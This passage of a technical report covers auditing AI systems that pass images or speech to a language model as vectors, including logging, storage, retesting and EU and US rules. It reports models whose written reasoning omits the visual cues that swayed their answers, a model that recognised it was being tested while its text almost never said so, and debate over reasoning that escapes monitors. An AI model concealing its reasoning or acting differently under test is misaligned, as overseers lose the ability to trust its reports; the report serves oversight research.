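2. **Will someone need to verify a figure, a name or a source?** If so, the original passage should reach the language model as text, and the system should keep a copy. Vectors can supply general background next to it, as long as the developer tests which of the two the answer follows when they disagree.

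3. **How much matched training data is there?** With a few dozen hours of speech, phonemes are worth trying before a free adapter, provided that an encoder trained on phonemes exists for the language. With plenty of data, the two perform about equally well, so the need for inspection can decide.

4. **Does the language model train together with the interface?** If it does, it can learn new meanings for familiar tokens, as in Convex Gate. A frozen language model makes the ordinary meaning a safer guess, though the developer still has to test it by changing a word and checking that the answer changes accordingly.

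5. **Does anything else reach the language model?** A system that receives both a transcript and audio vectors is only partly readable. The developer can put a false word in the transcript, leave the vectors alone and see which one the answer follows. If it follows the vectors, the transcript is not a reliable account of what the system heard.

6. **Who will read the output, and how much of it is there?** Someone can read the transcript of a minute of speech in less than a minute. For the same recording, Convex Gate produces 750 lists of 16 tokens, or 12,000 tokens in all. Phonemes are short enough to read, but the auditor has to know the notation or work with someone who does.

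## What to record and what an audit can certify

A hospital that uses a grafted system can log every prompt, answer and line of written reasoning and still have no record of what the language model received from an X-ray. That information arrives as adapter vectors, so the logs may lack the content that decided the answer.

### What a text log leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reviewers read it to find out why a model answered as it did. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested how much this reasoning reveals when something in a picture misleads the model. They asked multiple-choice questions about the colour of polygons and added marks to the pictures that suggested a wrong option, leaving the polygons unchanged. On 50 pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got right without the marks,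 it chose the suggested wrong colour 44 times when the marks were added. In 40 of those 44 cases, its reasoning did not mention the marks.

The researchers then added a written hint for the same wrong answer. Errors rose to 49, but only six of the explanations mentioned neither cue, so a reviewer who counted only unexplained errors would have thought the model had improved. Of the other 43 explanations, 35 named only the written hint, and just eight mentioned the marks in the picture. On a matched set of 40 pictures, when asked to state its evidence and any cues first, the model mentioned a cue in every wrong answer but still got 39 wrong.

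These are simple artificial pictures, and models differ a lot. The newer Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in only 8 of 48 cases. But *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found a similar gap between pictures and text in a wider range of models, using cues such as a thicker box around one of two objects. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning mentioned such cues much more often than other models, but still mentioned visual cues less often than written ones. Some of the reasoning supported the right answer and then abruptly switched to the wrong one. A reviewer can search a text log for such switches, even when the log doesn't show their cause.

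The visual details in written reasoning may also be wrong when the answer is right. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports this in models that include visual content in their reasoning, and found that corrupting that content hardly changed accuracy. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the description before it is accurate.

Someone looking at the saved pictures would probably notice the marks or the thick box, which is a good reason to save inputs along with the text. Looking at the input helps much less with a star's spectrum or a protein sequence. Inputs such as pictures and recordings can carry instructions that a text filter does not detect.

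### Readable reasoning or tested vectors

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the main case for keeping a model's reasoning in text. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. For longer reasoning it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so hard tasks leave behind text that people can usually understand. Latent reasoning models, which pass vectors back to themselves instead, might not need to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how monitorable a model's reasoning is, publish the results, and document any decision to deploy an architecture that makes monitoring harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly calls for standards for measuring monitorability and for using it in deployment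 decisions in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026).

Korbak and colleagues also warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a task doesn't require the model to think in writing. Much of what a grafted system does with a picture probably doesn't require this. The model may recognise a shadow on an X-ray without writing any steps, so readable reasoning offers the least protection where the adapter vectors matter most.

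The dispute became public in September 2026, over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that an anonymous source told *The Information* that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing each token. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

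Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates the argument with a four-layer model. If the data pass through the second and third layers three times, they go through eight steps, as in an ordinary eight-layer model. On this view, the important quantity is how much a model can compute between written tokens, whether or not it loops. The argument does not show that the change was harmless. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion piece, reports that OpenAI said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model.

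Other researchers have looked for evidence that vectors can be acceptable if the tools for reading them are good enough. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examines two latent reasoning models. Where the vectors were necessary for a correct answer, researchers could decode the expected reasoning steps in 65 to 93 percent of cases. A second method, which did not require knowing the expected steps in advance, found a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. A developer using it to trace an error would therefore usually have no verified explanation. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a simple linear map can rebuild written reasoning steps from the vectors with high fidelity.

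*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier work had interpreted as reasoning in vectors also appear in comparable models that don't feed vectors back, and even in untrained models. This is a reason to doubt such interpretations, which need an untrained baseline just as sparse autoencoders do.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a language model with about one billion parameters, some of which reasoned in text and some in vectors. They added a hint to each question and tried to detect when it had changed the answer. A probe on the hidden states at the answer was the most consistent method, whichever way the model reasoned. Reading the written steps worked as well as the probe in mathematics, where the steps often contradicted the answer, but not on general questions. They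 conclude that the task and the access to internal values matter more than whether the reasoning is in text. However, they had trained the models to follow hints, and they had labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have.

Readings of a model's internal activations can also add information to a readable chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test more than five percent of the time. In most of those evaluations, the model's own text almost never mentioned this. The descriptions can contain invented details, so these rates are better treated as leads to investigate than as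 measurements.

A developer of a grafted system can use vectors for some steps and text for others. A picture may have to enter as vectors, but the language model can still write out the reasoning that follows.

### Saving the vectors or recomputing them

An operator can save either the adapter vectors or the input and everything needed to recompute the vectors. Most systems use two bytes per number, so the size of the saved vectors is easy to calculate.

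| One item | Numbers | Size | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture in LLaVA | 2,359,296 | 4.7 MB | 472 GB |
| Picture in Qwen2.5-VL | 516,096 | 1.0 MB | 103 GB |
| Picture in Idefics2 | 262,144 | 0.5 MB | 52 GB |
| Minute of speech, 25 vectors a second, 4,096 numbers each | 6,144,000 | 12.3 MB | 1.2 TB |
| Star in the graft with Llama-8B | 32,768 | 0.07 MB | 7 GB |

Many organisations can store these amounts, but saving hidden states takes much more space. The hidden states at LLaVA's image positions add about 151 MB per picture across 32 layers. For Qwen3-VL, the operator has to save both the input vectors and the image vectors added in the first three layers, which makes the record about four times as large as the input vectors alone.

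The input is often smaller than the vectors. An uncompressed picture of 336 by 336 pixels takes 0.34 MB, a fourteenth of the size of LLaVA's vectors. A minute of speech, at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, takes 1.9 MB. An uncompressed chest X-ray of 2,500 by 3,000 pixels, at two bytes a pixel, takes 15 MB, which is more than the vectors, but hospitals normally archive X-rays, so the log needs only the X-ray's identifier and a checksum, a short code computed from the file and used to detect later changes.

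To recompute the vectors, the operator also needs the exact preprocessing code, the weights of the encoder and adapter, the software versions, the number format and the type of processor. Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but if a new version crops an X-ray differently or changes its brightness range, the encoder receives a different image. To reproduce the answer, the operator also needs the language model, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, and the settings for choosing each token. The operator needs to store large files, such as the model weights, only once per version.

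Recomputing a vector with the same weights may give a slightly different result, because processors round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Using another processor, or handling a different number of requests at once, can change the order. The difference is usually tiny, but it can alter an answer when two tokens have nearly equal scores. An operator who plans to recompute vectors should first save the originals for about 1,000 cases, then recompute them on the equipment an auditor would use and compare both the vectors and the answers.

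Saving inputs and versions is enough if that test succeeds, the operator keeps the inputs anyway, and nobody else can change the components. The operator needs to save the vectors if an outside supplier runs the encoder and may update it without notice, if the computation can't be reproduced, or if someone may later dispute what the language model received in a particular case. Most operators could save inputs and versions for every case, and vectors for all reported errors and a random one percent of the rest. For a million pictures in LLaVA, the vectors for that one percent take up about 47 GB.

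Saved vectors can't fully replace the input. If the X-ray is gone and a probe on the vectors indicates a fracture, nobody can check whether the patient had one.

Saved vectors also need the same protection as the data they came from, since a simple classifier can extract a speaker's emotion even from Convex Gate's unreadable token lists. Removing a patient's name from the file therefore doesn't make the vectors anonymous, and new methods may extract more from them later. A hospital should restrict access to vectors made from X-rays as it does to the X-rays themselves, and treat sending them to an outside auditor as sharing patient data. If it has to delete an X-ray, it should also delete the vectors made from it and any written descriptions of those vectors.

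### What to test again after a component changes

A new component can invalidate earlier tests even if the supplier describes it as an improvement. For instance, Yue and colleagues' encoder stopped working properly with a language model whose early layers differed from those it had trained with. The next table lists which earlier tests an auditor can keep if nothing else changes. The complete system needs new accuracy tests in every case.

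| Changed part | Results that still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Text-only accuracy; reference sets for contextual lookup | The match between patches and vectors; tests on small details; probes at every stage |
| Encoder | Text-only accuracy; reference sets | All probes; average vectors; readings; interventions |
| Adapter | Text-only accuracy; reference sets; encoder probes | Adapter and language-model probes; average vectors; readings; interventions |
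| Language model | Encoder probes, and adapter probes if the adapter stays | Text-only accuracy; reference sets; feature labels; verbalisers; interventions; tests of written answers |
| Number format or hardware | Encoder and adapter weights, if their checksums match | Recomputing saved cases; comparing answers |

An auditor should run the old and new versions on the same cases, because similar averages can hide many changed answers. Let b be the number of cases that only the old version gets right and c the number that only the new version gets right. Then

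$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

measures how far the difference exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose that a new encoder breaks 40 of 1,000 answers and repairs 22. Accuracy falls by only 1.8 points, but z is about 2.3, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large only about 2 percent of the time. The auditor should also read through the 40 broken cases. If most of them come from one scanner, the new version may be unsafe there while doing well everywhere else.

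### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many that affect jobs, credit or medical care, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the input data that led to a match.

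Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or stop it.

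These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. MedTech Europe, the medical technology trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for systems embedded in regulated products, including medical devices.

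An X-ray assistant would probably fall under the later date. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that legislators rejected a proposal to regulate AI medical devices through the medical-device rules alone. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had argued that under the proposal these devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 might still remove these devices from the high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

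None of the three articles mentions internal vectors. A provider could log the time, the input's identifier, the software version and the output, and argue that this satisfies Article 12. Article 14 gives an authority a better basis for asking about vectors, because under it, people overseeing a system should be able to interpret its output with the tools available. If a provider has a probe that detects misread X-rays, an authority could ask why radiologists don't see the probe's results. This is only one possible reading, and no authority can enforce these duties until they apply.

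Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes reporting on monitorability part of a filing to the AI Office. That reporting concerns a model's written reasoning, so it wouldn't reveal what an adapter passed to the model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as draft guidance for medical devices. The draft is non-binding, and the final version is on the FDA's B-list of lower-priority documents. The guidance covers the device's whole lifetime and recommends what a manufacturer should submit, including a description of the model, its data, its validation and plans for monitoring its performance. The appendices add advice on usability testing and an example of a model card, a short public summary of a model's purpose,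 performance and limits. A manufacturer could apparently follow this advice without saving or reading an adapter vector.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes after approval. A manufacturer can get advance approval for planned updates and then make them without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A manufacturer that expects to retrain its adapter could describe the change and the tests in such a plan. An unplanned switch to another encoder could still require a new submission.

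### A sample audit statement

An auditor can certify how a specific version behaved on a described set of inputs, but not that its vectors contain no other important information. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For example, a system that misses no findings in an audit of 300 X-rays could still miss a finding in about one X-ray in a hundred.

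The following statement concerns an imaginary assistant that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and all its figures are invented.

> This statement covers release 3.2 of the assistant, used with a radiologist who reviews every draft. The auditors had the preprocessing code and the weights of the encoder, adapter and language model. They used 4,000 X-rays of adults from two hospitals, labelled by two radiologists who had not seen the assistant's drafts. The complete system reported a collapsed lung in 276 of the 300 X-rays that showed one (92 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 88 to 95) and in 111 of the other 3,700 (3 percent). Without the X-rays, it reported a collapsed lung in 9 of the same 300 cases. In 100 X-rays of healthy lungs, the auditors replaced the adapter vectors in one region with vectors from a collapsed lung. The assistant then reported a collapsed lung in 71 drafts, compared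 with 4 when the vectors came from another healthy lung. On a second computer, 998 of 1,000 saved cases produced the same findings. The auditors also trained a linear probe on the adapter vectors. On equal numbers of X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, it was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The vectors therefore contain information about this finding, although the language model may use different information. Contextual lookup returned words related to the chest for 58 percent of the vectors but did not distinguish the left lung from the right. A verbaliser ranked a true description above one with a single false finding in 54 of 100 comparisons, which is not clearly better than guessing, so the auditors did not rely on its descriptions. They do not know whether the assistant recognises the collapsed lung itself or the chest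 drain that doctors often insert to treat it, because only 22 of the 300 X-rays showed a collapsed lung without a drain. They did not test X-rays of children or X-rays from portable machines, and cannot rule out different behaviour on X-rays unlike those they tested. The vectors may contain other information that influences the drafts, and the reasons the assistant gives in its drafts may not be the real ones. This statement no longer applies if the manufacturer changes the preprocessing, encoder, adapter, language model or number format. The hospital must keep the X-ray's identifier, the prompt, the draft and all version numbers for each case, and the adapter vectors for every case in which a radiologist corrects a finding about a collapsed lung.
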